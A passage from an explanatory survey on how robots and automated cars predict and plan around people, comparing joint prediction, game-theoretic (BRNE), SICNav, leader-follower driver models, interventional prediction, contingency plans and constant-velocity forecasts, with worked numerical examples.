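The term $\psi$ was an educated guess. Vemula, Muelling and Oh (2017), in *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, objected that a hand-made term based only on distance can capture only simple interactions, and that the basic model needs to know everyone's destination in advance. Their model lays a grid around each person, counts the other people in each cell, and predicts the person's velocity from those counts and an inferred destination. They trained it on recorded pedestrians and found that it predicted paths over longer periods more accurately than a state-of-the-art alternative. But the recordings show how much room people make for each other, so a planner that uses such a model for a robot assumes that people will treat the robot as another pedestrian.

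Trautman and Patel took a different approach and removed the adjustable settings. If an engineer tunes $\alpha$ and $h$ to one set of recordings, they argue, the model acquires a willingness to compromise that nothing in the current observations supports. In their method, first-order interacting Gaussian processes, the average path in a person's forecast is the person's "intent" and the spread around it is their "flexibility", meaning their willingness to compromise about it. The planner looks for the paths $x^R$ and $x^1, \dots, x^n$ that maximise

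$$\sum_{i}\sum_{t,\tau}\log\!\left(1 - e^{-\lVert x^R_t - x^i_\tau\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}\right) \;-\; \tfrac12\, d_R(x^R, \mu^R)^2 \;-\; \tfrac12 \sum_i d_i(x^i, \mu^i)^2.$$

The first part rewards separation between the robot and each person. Its scale, $\sigma^2$, is set by adding the robot's spread to the person's. The other parts penalise departures from the intents $\mu$, measuring each distance $d$ in units of that party's own spread. Newton's method, which improves a candidate solution step by step, searches from several starting paths and finds a new plan in about 0.2 seconds on a laptop. To keep the problem manageable, the model leaves out how people avoid one another.

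This formula determines who gives way. Suppose that, in one dimension and at one moment, the robot and a person must move apart by a total of half a metre. The best plan under the formula divides that distance in proportion to their variances. If the person's standard deviation is 0.4 metres and the robot's is 0.2, the variances are in a ratio of four to one, so the plan has the person move 0.4 metres and the robot 0.1. The same holds for the original model, since its $\psi$ also depends only on distances.

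That is a questionable way to measure willingness, because the spread of a forecast reflects how much the forecaster doesn't know. Someone wandering along looking at a phone is hard to predict, so the model gives them a large spread and predicts that they will do most of the avoiding. Someone walking straight at the robot is easy to predict, so the model treats them as stubborn, although they may be about to step aside. Trautman and Patel accept that flexibility may change during an encounter and that it is unclear how to measure this. Their test used recorded crowds, so it could not settle the question.

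### People with objectives of their own

The main objection to joint prediction is that the planner in effect chooses everyone's path, because it searches over people's paths as well as the robot's to find the most probable future. Sun, Baldini and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed strategy Nash equilibrium for crowd navigation*, argue that such methods treat people as sharing one objective with the robot. Samavi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *SICNav*, add that pedestrians on a packed pavement may be competing for space.

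The doorway from the beginning shows what can go wrong. Suppose the joint distribution contains four futures:

| | Person waits | Person walks on |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Robot waits | 0.10 | 0.30 |

In the most probable future, the robot goes and the person waits, so the robot goes. But if the robot goes, the chance that the person also walks on is 0.25 out of 0.60, or 42%. The planner has used the best case as its forecast. Trautman and colleagues concede that steering by the most probable future assumes that the forecast describes people correctly, and add that "presumably, this is untrue".

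The objection doesn't defeat joint prediction as such. A joint distribution can include people who never yield, or who yield only to large machines. The trouble comes from an interaction term that treats all parties alike, and from reading off a single future as the plan. Sun and colleagues try to fix both with game theory. In their method, Bayesian Recursive Nash Equilibrium (BRNE), everyone has a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over paths. Party $i$ wants to minimise

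$$J_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \mathbb{E}_{p_i, p_j}\big[r(s_i, s_j)\big] + D(p_i \,\Vert\, p_i').$$

Here $r$ is the risk of collision between two paths and $p_i'$ is what $i$ would do with nobody else around. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the strategy $p_i$ has moved from $p_i'$. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no party can do better by changing only its own. To find one, the algorithm goes round the parties and updates each in turn,

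$$p_i(s) \;\propto\; p_i'(s)\,\exp\Big(-\sum_{j \ne i}\mathbb{E}_{p_j}\big[r(s, s_j)\big]\Big),$$

until nothing changes. Paths that would probably lead to a collision lose weight, while paths close to the original intent keep theirs.

Suppose a robot has no preference between the left and right sides of a corridor, and an oncoming person favours the left 60 to 40. The risk is 3 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. The first update lowers the robot's probability of going left from 50% to 35%, and the person's then rises from 60% to 78%. After a few more rounds, the robot goes right with a probability of about 94% and the person goes left with a probability of about 95%. The robot's computer calculates all these updates using a model of the person, so a slight preference becomes near certainty before either of them has moved.

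Sun and colleagues prove that the procedure always settles on an equilibrium, and that it reduces the total expected risk of collision by at least as much as everyone's strategies change, as measured by $D$. Their proof uses a single function, the sum of every pair's risk and every party's departure from its intent. When one party changes its strategy, this function changes by the same amount as the quantity that party is trying to minimize. The parties are therefore less independent than the word "game" implies, because although each has its own destination, they all weigh a collision against a detour exactly as the robot does.

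Simulations by Sun and colleagues give an idea of how much BRNE depends on this assumption. When the algorithm planned for all six agents in a simulated crowd, its faster version had collisions in 4% of trials. When it controlled only the robot, and the other five agents followed a different avoidance rule, it had collisions in 18%. On recordings of real crowds, in which people can't cooperate, it had one collision in 33 episodes, compared with 37 for the same navigation system without the equilibrium step. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to fast replanning, which lets the robot soon detect that someone isn't giving way. A four-legged robot running BRNE also completed ten crossings among four to ten people without a collision or a freeze. But the participants had been asked to treat the robot as "a walking person or dog", which comes close to asking them to make room for it.

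### SICNav and its model of polite people

SICNav, short for Safe and Interactive Crowd Navigation, gives people a simpler rule and the robot a stricter plan. The rule is optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), which engineers originally developed for swarms of robots. Each person picks the velocity $v$ closest to the one they would prefer, subject to a speed limit and one constraint for each neighbour $l$:

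$$\min_v \lVert v - v_{\text{pref}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert v \rVert \le v_{\max}, \quad n_l^{\top} v \ge \rho_l .$$

Each constraint rules out velocities that would lead to a collision within the next few seconds, assuming the neighbour also adjusts its velocity. In standard ORCA, each side makes half of the necessary change.

SICNav places each person's ORCA problem inside the robot's own planning problem. At the upper level, the planner looks for the path that best brings the robot to its goal without hitting anyone. At the lower level, each person's predicted movement must solve their ORCA problem given where the robot will be. Nested optimisation problems are hard to solve quickly, so Samavi and colleagues replace each lower problem with the equations that its solution must satisfy. This produces a single large problem, which a computer can solve ten times a second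 for a few people. Each candidate plan includes its own predicted human reactions, so SICNav is close to conditional prediction.

In SICNav's model, the robot and the people have separate objectives, so the objection to assuming a common one doesn't apply. But the robot's cost function counts its distance from the goal and its control effort, and gives no weight to where the people end up. A plan that sends somebody on a detour is rated as highly as one that doesn't, as long as the robot arrives equally soon, so the robot may exploit people's politeness.

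ORCA is also a strong assumption about people. Trautman and colleagues had tried steering the cafeteria robot with an earlier, related method, but rejected it, partly because it behaved erratically with noisy tracking data and partly because people don't choose their velocities by a set rule. SICNav uses ORCA only to predict people, and can correct its predictions a tenth of a second later. In 80 laboratory runs with one to three people, SICNav kept closer to the shortest path than the same planner with constant-velocity forecasts. With two people, its average deviation was 0.13 metres instead of 0.30. With three, it spent 0.36 seconds per run too close to someone instead of 0.77, but with one or two people it spent slightly longer too close than the constant-velocity version.

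Samavi and colleagues also had two people walk straight at the robot without trying to avoid it. The planner kept predicting that they would go around. Since they didn't, each new plan began with the robot reversing, and it backed away for about eight seconds until the people stopped. It then drove around them to its goal. Samavi and colleagues present this as evidence of robustness, and the robot did avoid hitting anyone. But it had space behind it, and in a dense crowd someone would have been standing there.

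Samavi, Lem and colleagues (2025) try to improve the forecast of where people want to go. Their version, *SICNav-Diffusion*, uses a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into samples, to generate several possible futures for all the people at once. ORCA then adjusts these futures so that nobody collides. If a person passes on the left in some samples and on the right in others, and the robot's plan goes right, the weights shift towards the samples in which the person goes left. This can be a sensible account of how people respond, but it can also be wishful thinking, because the planner picks the human future that suits its plan and has no estimate of how often people actually choose it.

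The new tests included a variant that guessed each person's goal by projecting their current velocity, as the original SICNav had done on the real robot. In the original simulations, that approach had frozen much less often than a planner that used constant-velocity forecasts and did not model human reactions. In the new simulations it froze more often than that planner, 0.73 times per second against 0.55, although it had fewer collisions. The simulated people now differed in how much clearance they wanted, how far ahead they looked and how fast they could walk, and the robot could not observe these differences. The corridor was also narrower, so the hidden differences may not fully explain the reversal. Still, it is a reason for caution about results obtained with simulated people who all follow the planner's own rule with the same settings. The diffusion version handled the new people better,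 freezing 0.20 times per second.

In the team's 240 laboratory runs with real people, the same variant drove people off their paths when it moved among two or three of them. When someone swerved to avoid the robot, the velocity-based forecast treated the swerve as their intended direction, so the robot turned into the space they had left and they had to swerve further. This intrusion pushed people away, so the robot spent less time within 0.45 metres of anyone than the versions with learned forecasts did. A safety score based on distance therefore rewards intrusion, and made this variant look the most considerate.

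The diffusion version covered 8.86 kilometres outdoors, driving autonomously 99% of the time and meeting up to eight pedestrians at once. *Deploying SICNav in the Field* (Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original version covered 6.73 kilometres of a Munich university campus, with a human operator taking over 49 times, or about once every 137 metres. More than half of the takeovers happened on the pavement, which the team attributes mainly to the robot's inability to detect downward steps. The sensors detected only about three people at a time on average. To plan quickly enough, the robot predicted reactions for the two people most likely to collide with it soonest and treated everyone else as a static obstacle. These trials show that the method can run on a real robot, but it would treat most people in a dense crowd as static obstacles, and dense crowds are where the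 freezing problem arises.

### Unequal and uncertain cooperation

Most of these planners assume a fixed degree of cooperation. None of the versions described so far watches a particular person and estimates how willing that person is to make room. The simplest way to represent such differences is to give each person a weight. In Sun and colleagues' update, one could multiply the risk term by a number $\lambda_i$:

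$$p_i(s) \;\propto\; p_i'(s)\,\exp\Big(-\lambda_i\sum_{j \ne i}\mathbb{E}_{p_j}\big[r(s, s_j)\big]\Big).$$

A person with $\lambda_i = 1$ avoids collisions as much as the robot does, and a person with $\lambda_i = 0$ takes no notice of anyone. If the oncoming person in the earlier example has $\lambda_i = 0$, they stay at 60 to 40, and the robot's best strategy is to go right with a probability of 65% instead of 94%. The difference of 29 percentage points comes from the assumption that the person would cooperate.

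Research on driving has a related measure called social value orientation. It is an angle $\varphi$ that describes how a person weighs their own reward $r_{\text{self}}$ against another party's:

$$u = \cos\varphi \; r_{\text{self}} + \sin\varphi \; r_{\text{other}}.$$

At 0 degrees the person cares only about themselves, at 45 degrees they give themselves and the other party equal weight, and at a negative angle they want the other party to lose out. Sun and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Schwarting and others that estimated this angle for human drivers during interactions by finding the value that best explained what each driver had just done. The estimates made predictions of the drivers' next actions more accurate. This is the most direct answer to the objection that joint prediction gives everyone the same objective, because the machine now has to infer each person's objective.

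The machine can also remain undecided. Suppose that 70% of people give way to a robot at a doorway. Of those who do, 80% have visibly slowed down by the time they are two metres away, compared with 10% of those who don't. If someone reaches that point without slowing, the probability that they will give way falls to

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.9} \approx 0.34.$$

A planner with this estimate could approach slowly, keep enough distance to stop, and wait to commit until the person had shown what they intended. This would take a little more time with cooperative people but prevent most collisions with uncooperative ones.

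However, the calculation treats slowing down as a fixed sign of character. The person may have kept their pace because the robot approached so cautiously that it seemed to be giving way. If the robot had approached at full speed, the same person might have slowed down. The figures of 80% and 10% therefore apply only to one way of approaching the door, and the planner needs a separate set for each of the others.

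## The view that each plan needs its own prediction of how people respond

At the doorway, the figures on who slows down and who gives way held for only one way of approaching it. Conditional prediction deals with this by making a separate forecast for every candidate plan: one for what the person will do if the robot speeds up, another for what they will do if it slows down. In the planner's cost, the forecast now depends on the robot's path $f^R$:

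$$J(f^R \mid z) = \int c(f^R, f)\; p(f \mid z, f^R)\; df.$$

A joint distribution also contains these forecasts, but the original joint planner follows the single most probable future. A conditional planner instead scores each of its plans against the predicted response to that plan. In the doorway table, the joint planner sent the robot ahead despite a 42% chance that the person would walk on as well. Suppose a conflict causes a delay of 20 seconds, letting the person through causes one of 3, and a standoff in which both wait causes one of 6. The average delay is then 0.42 × 20 = 8.4 seconds if the robot goes and 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 6 = 3.75 seconds if it waits, so a conditional planner waits.

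Cars are a natural test case for this view, because a merge or a turn across traffic often works only if somebody brakes.

### A driver who responds to the car

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, modelled a human driver as someone who makes the best response to whatever the automated car does. Write $u_R$ for the car's steering and acceleration over the next few seconds, $u_H$ for the driver's, and $x_0$ for the starting positions and speeds. The driver has a reward function $R_H$, and the model predicts

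$$u_H^*(x_0, u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x_0, u_R, u_H).$$

The car then maximises its own reward with that response built in:

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x_0, u_R, u_H^*(x_0, u_R)\big).$$

Game theorists call this a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game. The leader commits to an action, and the follower chooses its best response.

The driver's reward is a weighted sum of simple features, such as speed, position in the lane and distance from other cars. The weights come from inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the reward that best explains recorded behaviour. The recordings came from one person driving in a simulator among automated cars on fixed routes. That person had to adapt to cars that did not adapt in return, as the follower does.

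To improve a plan step by step, the planner has to compute how a small change in $u_R$ would change the driver's response. At the driver's best response the slope of $R_H$ is zero, and differentiating that condition gives

$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}.$$

In a one-dimensional example, the car pushes in by an amount $r$ and the driver gives way by $h$. The driver's reward is $R_H = -w h^2 - (r-h)^2$, where $w$ is how much the driver dislikes giving way. The driver's best response is $h^* = r/(1+w)$, so a driver with $w = 1$ gives up half of what the car takes, and one with $w = 4$ gives up a fifth.

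With this model, the planner produced manoeuvres that nobody had programmed as signals. In Sadigh and colleagues' work, a car merges behind a human driver when its planner treats the driver as a moving obstacle. When the planner accounts for the driver's response, the car merges ahead and relies on the driver to brake. At a four-way stop, the car backs up slightly so that the other driver will go first.

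In the user study, ten licensed drivers used a steering wheel and pedals in a simple two-dimensional simulator. In control runs, the automated car had an ordinary reward for driving fast and avoiding collisions. In the other runs, the reward had an extra term for an effect on the human driver: slowing down, moving to the left or right, or crossing an intersection first. Drivers went more slowly when the car's reward penalised their speed, they moved to whichever side the reward favoured, and more of them crossed first when the car backed up (p < 0.001 in every comparison). Their speeds changed in the direction the model predicted, but didn't follow the predicted curve.

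This is good evidence that a car can influence drivers on purpose, even with a crude model of them. It is weaker evidence that conditional prediction prevents freezing or intrusion, because the two sets of runs differed in the car's reward, not in its model of the driver. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) do compare conditional prediction with a planner that treats the person as a moving obstacle, and they report that planning is more efficient when it accounts for the person's response. But drivers in a simulator have little reason to fear a crash, and a sample of ten is too small to include many stubborn drivers.

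### Why the leader becomes aggressive

*Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, an overview of this line of work, describes the resulting manoeuvres as "more assertive, more efficient, and in many settings safer". They are more assertive because the driver model penalises collisions far more than braking. It therefore predicts that the driver will brake as hard as necessary, and a planner that relies on this prediction can take almost any gap.

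Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second merges ahead of a driver travelling at 20. To avoid hitting it, the driver has to slow by 5 metres per second before the gap $d$ between them closes, which takes a steady deceleration of at least $5^2/(2d)$.

| Gap when the car merges | Braking needed if the driver starts at once | Braking needed after a one-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.6 m/s² | 0.8 m/s² |
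| 10 m | 1.3 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| 6 m | 2.1 m/s² | 12.5 m/s², more than ordinary brakes can deliver |
| 3 m | 4.2 m/s² | Collision after 0.6 seconds |

If the driver responds at once, none of the four merges ends in a crash, so a planner that gains by merging early has no reason to wait for the larger gaps. With a one-second delay, two of the four merges end in a crash.

Sadigh's model has no delay of this kind. A real driver has to guess the car's plan from what it has done so far, but the planner assumes the guess is correct, on the grounds that people can extrapolate a few seconds ahead. The modelled driver can therefore start braking before the car has begun to move over.

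The car's reward also leaves out the trouble it causes the driver. Making the driver brake hard doesn't lower the car's reward as long as the two don't touch. SICNav's cost function has the same gap. An engineer can fix this by having the car maximise $R_R + \beta R_H$, where $\beta$ sets how much the driver's reward counts. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) approaches the same problem through testing. It measures how safe human drivers feel in a simulated merge and how they rate the other vehicle's driving, then compares the results with merges between two human drivers. A larger $\beta$ makes the car more considerate towards the driver in the model, but it doesn't help a real driver who reacts later than the model predicts.

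### Learned forecasts and the INTERACT method

A reward function with a handful of features leaves out much of what drivers do. The usual alternative is a neural network trained on recorded traffic to do what researchers have, since 2021, called conditional behaviour prediction. During training, the network receives everyone's past movements and the path one chosen vehicle took over the next few seconds, and learns to predict the paths of the others. On the road, a candidate plan takes the place of the recorded path. Comparing the forecasts with and without the plan also shows which drivers' behaviour depends on the car, so the planner can focus its computation on them.

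A planner may consider hundreds of plans several times a second, and making a separate forecast for each takes a lot of computation. In *INTERACT*, Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of forecasts to five. They argue that people react mainly to a car's apparent goal, such as merging early, and much less to its exact path, so one forecast can cover a group of similar plans.

The method first takes the centre lines of the car's route and the neighbouring lanes from the map. It draws smooth curves from the car's current position to each line and combines every curve with five speed profiles. A curve can join the next lane soon, for an urgent lane change, or farther on, for a gradual one. The program keeps five of these candidates as "anchors", each four seconds long. It picks the highest-scoring candidate first, then adds others as far as possible from those already chosen,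 so that the five represent different manoeuvres.

The next step is to forecast how traffic would respond to each anchor. The predictor, an existing network called SMART, generates traffic in half-second steps, much as a language model generates text word by word. At each step it samples a short movement for every vehicle, based on everything that has happened so far. For the automated car, the program replaces the sampled movement with the next half-second of the anchor. The other vehicles' later movements therefore respond to the anchor as it unfolds.

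Each anchor $\tau_i$ now has its own forecast $\hat Y_i$, and the program searches nearby for a better plan. It maximises

$$J_i(u) = S\big(\text{path}(u), \hat Y_i\big) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert x_t(u) - x_t^i\rVert.$$

The term $S$ scores a plan's safety, progress and comfort against the forecast. The second term is a trust-region penalty, which grows with the average distance between the plan's positions $x_t(u)$ and the anchor's positions $x_t^i$. In each of ten rounds, the search draws 24 variations of the car's controls and keeps the best six, around which it draws the next 24. The program then picks the best of the five refined plans, having scored 1,200 plans with five forecasts. At the published speed of about 0.17 seconds per forecast, computing a separate forecast for each of the 1,200 plans, one after another, would take more than three minutes.

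The penalty matters because the forecast holds only near its anchor. When Distelzweig and colleagues removed it, the refined plans made more progress but left less time to a possible collision. The search had found plans that looked good only because the other cars in the forecast were still reacting to the original anchor. The default penalty limits this, but distance in metres is only a rough guide to whether other cars will react differently. When two cars are level at the end of a merging lane, arriving half a second later may decide who goes first. The program also drops the penalty for any anchor whose forecast contains a collision. This lets the plan avoid the collision, but it makes the forecast unreliable where a conflict is most likely.

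Picking the best of several forecasts is also risky when each is a single random draw. Suppose three of the five anchors are merges, the other driver yields half the time, and the draws are independent. The chance that the driver yields in at least one of the three forecasts is $1 - 0.5^3$, or 87.5%, and the planner will tend to choose that one. Replanning with new draws may correct the choice, as long as the car has not yet committed to the merge.

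### Observing a merge and carrying one out

There is a deeper problem with learning responses from recordings. Suppose half of all drivers would yield to a car that merged in front of them and half would not. Human drivers can often tell which is which, perhaps because the other driver eases off slightly. They merge in front of 80% of those who would yield and 10% of those who wouldn't. In 1,000 encounters:

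| | Drivers who would yield | Drivers who would not | Share who yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| All encounters | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Encounters in which a human driver merges | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| Encounters in which a car merges regardless | 500 | 500 | 50% |

The 89% figure correctly describes the recordings, and a network that learns it will predict further recordings well, but it is wrong for a car that merges regardless. Suppose a successful merge saves 5 seconds and a refusal loses the equivalent of 20. The planner computes an average gain of 2.2 seconds from merging, but the car would actually lose an average of 7.5.

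Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, brought this kind of objection against conditional behaviour prediction. They use a distinction from the theory of causality between seeing something happen and making it happen. Write $r_t$ for the car's movement at step $t$, $h_t$ for the human driver's, and $h_{<t}$ and $r_{<t}$ for everything before that step. Someone who has seen the car's whole path $r$ should predict the driver's path with

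$$p(h \mid r) \;\propto\; \prod_t p(h_t \mid h_{<t}, r_{<t})\; p(r_t \mid h_{<t}, r_{<t}).$$

If the car instead carries out $r$ whatever the driver does, the right forecast is

$$p(h \mid do(r)) \;=\; \prod_t p(h_t \mid h_{<t}, r_{<t}).$$

The extra factor in the first formula is the probability that a human in the car's place would have made each move, given what the other driver had done so far. People rarely accelerate into a junction unless the other driver has slowed down, so a person's acceleration is evidence that the other driver slowed down. The first formula treats the car's acceleration the same way, but that acceleration is not evidence when a planner has fixed the car's path in advance.

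Tang and colleagues demonstrated the difference with two simulated cars heading for the same point, each 15 metres away. The human-driven car was moving at 8 metres per second and the robot car at 5. Both followed a standard model of driving with random variations in acceleration, and the car that would reach the point sooner at its current speed had right of way. At first this was the human-driven car, which would arrive in 1.9 seconds, compared with 3 for the robot car. The robot car planned to accelerate hard, at 5 metres per second squared, up to 10 metres per second.

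In the conditional forecast, the human always yielded and the cars never collided. When the robot car carried out the plan in 10,000 simulated trials, the human sometimes didn't yield, and otherwise began to brake much later than forecast. This happened because the human had the right of way for most of the first second, and was less than 10 metres from the crossing point by the time the right of way passed to the robot car. In the conditional forecast, the human slowed earlier, in response to an acceleration that hadn't happened yet.

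Tang and colleagues tested whether real predictors have the same fault by examining Trajectron++, a network that predicts the paths of road users, on nuScenes, a large public dataset of recorded traffic. They divided the car's future path into three two-second segments and measured how much each segment improved the forecast of the other vehicles over the first two seconds. The second and third segments should not improve that forecast, since other drivers could not have seen them yet.

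The measure was the Shapley value, which divides a total among several contributors. Let $\nu(S)$ be the accuracy of the forecast when the network receives the true path for the segments in the set $S$ and a randomly generated path for the rest. With $n$ segments in the set $N$, the contribution of segment $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}\big(\nu(S \cup \{j\}) - \nu(S)\big),$$

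which averages the difference that segment makes over all combinations of the others. For the final position in the forecast, the three segments reduced the error by 3.3, 1.2 and 1.1 centimetres on average. About 40% of the improvement thus came from movements that the other drivers had no way of reacting to. Tang and colleagues traced the leak to one part of the network, which receives a summary of the whole future path. With that part blocked, the contributions were 1.6, 0.0 and 0.0 centimetres.

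These effects are small and vary widely from case to case. They could still be harmful, because most recorded traffic involves little negotiation, and an average over all of it may hide large errors in the few encounters where someone has to give way. But Tang and colleagues did not use either version to control a car, so their test shows a fault in the forecast but doesn't measure how much danger it causes.

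They also show why the fault improves scores on ordinary benchmarks. Compared with a version that received no plan, the leaking network improved the main measure of probabilistic accuracy by 13.4% and the repaired one by only 4.8%. The recorded drivers were reacting to each other, so knowing a driver's future movements helps to reconstruct what the others had just done. Anyone choosing a predictor by that score would have picked the leaking network, which is less suitable for planning.

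### Interventional training and its limits

The direct reply is to train or run the network so that the car's future can't affect earlier predictions. Tang and colleagues call this interventional prediction. They also suggest training one model on everyone's movements and then imposing the planned path on it step by step. INTERACT does this when it overwrites the car's half-second movements. Distelzweig and colleagues call this procedure "exact conditioning", but exact conditioning would also reweight the other drivers' movements by how well they explain the anchor, as the extra factor in the formula does. INTERACT's procedure is better in this respect because it leaves out that reweighting.

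An earlier network, described by Banijamali, Rohani and colleagues in *Prediction by Anticipation* (2020), has a similar structure. It first computes where an action will take the car and then predicts how everything else changes, one step at a time. The researchers reason that other road users see the effect of the car's action but not the action itself. They say the network learns a correlation, which they do not assume is causal.

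That caveat matters because getting the order of events right does not correct the 89% estimate. In the merging example, the merge comes before the yielding, so the forecast uses no information from the future. The error comes from the cue human drivers used to judge that a particular person would yield. Suppose the cue was easing off the accelerator, which 80% of the yielders and 10% of the others did, and human drivers merged whenever they saw it. Then 400 of the 450 people who eased off would yield, which is again 89%, but only 100 of the 550 who didn't, or 18%.

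If the sensors are too coarse to record the easing off, the network will predict 89% for every driver and still pass the Shapley test. If they do record it, the network can learn that the 89% applies to drivers who ease off. But human drivers never tried merging in front of someone who had not eased off, so the data contains no examples of such a merge and the 18% does not appear in it.

Adding invented manoeuvres to the training data doesn't help much either, because, as Banijamali and colleagues point out, the other cars in a recording won't react to a manoeuvre that never took place. Tang and colleagues call correct ordering in time only "the basic requirement" for a good interventional model, and recommend a detector that warns when a plan is unlike anything in the training data. Such a detector would rightly flag a merge in front of a driver who hasn't slowed down. The planner would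 then have no usable forecast for that merge, and if it rejected every flagged plan, the car could freeze again.

### Simulated drivers and backup plans

A simulator can supply the missing merges, because the car can carry out any plan in it as often as necessary, but it needs realistic simulated drivers. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (Isele, 2019) calls this a "chicken and egg" problem, since a realistic test of a car that negotiates requires other drivers who negotiate. Isele controlled the simulated drivers with simple rules that his planner had no access to. Each driver has two random thresholds for how far the merging car has moved across. The driver starts to react when the car passes one threshold and yields when it passes the other. In between, the driver accelerates to close the gap. One driver may therefore let the car in immediately, while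 another blocks it briefly before backing off. These drivers can test whether a planner copes with refusal, but not how common refusal is, because Isele chose the thresholds.

Isele's planner was designed for traffic so dense that the average gap could be as small as 2.4 metres, half the length of the car. A planner that waits for a sufficient gap may wait forever. His planner first compares the available gaps by their size, their distance and the estimated willingness of the driver behind each one to yield. It doesn't always choose the most promising gap, since a slightly worse one may leave several others to try afterwards. The car then begins to move across and watches that driver. The estimate of success with the driver starts at 0.5 and changes after each observation by the rule

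$$P_t = \alpha P_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,o_t,$$

where $o_t$ is 1 if the driver appears to be yielding and 0 if not. With $\alpha = 0.7$, for example, one observation moves the estimate to 0.65 or 0.35.

The safety of the method does not rest on that estimate. The planner discards any manoeuvre that would lead to a collision if the driver refused, however unlikely the refusal. Every attempt to merge must include a way out, such as slowing down and returning to the original lane. In general terms, a contingency plan has a shared first part $u_0$ and two continuations, $u_Y$ if the driver yields and $u_N$ if not:

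$$\min_{u_0,\,u_Y,\,u_N}\; p\,C(u_0, u_Y) + (1-p)\,C(u_0, u_N), \quad \text{with both branches free of collisions}.$$

The probability of yielding, $p$, affects the expected time saved but does not appear in the safety condition. An overconfident forecast will therefore waste time without causing a crash. Suppose that edging across first saves 4 seconds if the driver yields and loses 3 if they refuse. Using the 89% from the recordings, the planner computes an average gain of 3.2 seconds. At the true 50%, the average gain is only 0.5 seconds, whereas merging outright lost 7.5.

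This is the best of the replies because it works even when nobody knows how often people actually yield. But the planner must consider the right kinds of refusal, and Isele warns that a response the planner did not predict may still be dangerous. It also needs room to retreat, since a car halfway into a lane can go back only if the space behind it is still free, and a robot in a packed corridor may have nowhere to go. INTERACT has no branch for refusal. Each anchor comes with one predicted response, and if the driver does something else, the car depends on its next round of planning to recover.

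Edging across also gives the car information about other drivers. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues add to the car's reward the amount by which an action is expected to reduce its uncertainty about the driver. Their simulated car inches into an intersection to find out whether it can go through, and learns more about drivers than a car that only watches. Because the car chooses when to probe, the responses are closer to interventional data, which recordings lack. But each probe is a small intrusion, and people may respond differently once they are used to such cars, because drivers who have learned that the car always keeps a way out have less reason to let it in.

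## The view that simple forecasts and fast replanning are enough

A car edging into a lane can get more information by observing the next driver for half a second than by making a long forecast. Sceptics of elaborate human models would rely on such observation everywhere. They argue that a model of how people respond adds its own errors and takes time to compute, while a planner that measures people's positions ten times a second can correct a crude forecast before its errors matter.

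Simple arithmetic supports this view, at least for slow robots. Suppose someone walking at 1.3 metres per second suddenly turns 90 degrees. The error in a constant-velocity forecast then grows by 1.8 metres per second, but it is only 0.18 metres when the robot measures again a tenth of a second later. That error is tolerable for a robot moving at 0.8 metres per second, which can stop within 0.32 metres by braking at 1 metre per second squared. A car travelling at 15 metres per second, however, needs 2.5 seconds to stop even if it brakes hard, and by then the pedestrian is 4.6 metres from the predicted position.

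Many current systems work this way. In *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation*, Li and Garcke (2026) propose a planner that is a recent type of neural network but still receives constant-velocity forecasts and replans every quarter of a second. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* also uses constant-velocity forecasts for pedestrians who are walking straight.

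### The case for constant velocity

*What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) provides the classic evidence. It compared the constant-velocity forecast with the leading neural networks of the time, using recordings of 1,950 pedestrians in five scenes. Each model received 3.2 seconds of a person's movement and had to predict the next 4.8 seconds. The networks were trained on four scenes and tested on the fifth. The constant-velocity forecast had an average displacement error (ADE) of 0.39 metres, against 0.44 and 0.45 metres for two of the networks.

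The result was closer to a tie than a win for constant velocity. In one scene, outside a hotel, most people walked at right angles to the usual direction in the other four, and training had biased the networks toward that usual direction. When Schöller and colleagues randomly rotated the training paths, one network's average error fell from 0.79 to 0.41 metres, almost level with constant velocity. Still, the networks had far more information and gained nothing from it. They predicted just as well from a person's latest movement alone as from the full history.

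A further test by Schöller and colleagues seems to undermine joint and conditional prediction. When they gave a network the recent movements of each person's 12 nearest neighbours, its error rose from 0.41 to 0.45 metres. Even the neighbours' true future positions did not help. The researchers concluded that interactions are either too complex to predict or too rare to matter much for accuracy. But the average error can be small even when a forecast misses the interactions that matter most to a robot. If one pedestrian in ten steps 0.3 metres aside, missing every sidestep adds only 3 centimetres to the average error, yet in the corridor a sidestep of that size decided whether the robot could get through. The recordings also contain no robots, so the test did not measure how people respond to one.

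Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023), in *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, took the comparison to a real machine, a self-balancing Honda robot that crossed a space of 3.6 by 4.5 metres. Ten times a second, its controller compared ten directions of travel over the next second and took the one with the lowest expected cost. One version used constant-velocity forecasts. The other two used S-GAN, a neural network from 2018 that generates possible future paths for everyone present, with either one sample or 20. Each version faced three kinds of behaviour:

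- Three cooperative people walked naturally between the corners of the space while the robot crossed it (20 trials per version).
- One aggressive person swapped corners with the robot, walking straight and leaving it to avoid the collision (10 trials per version).
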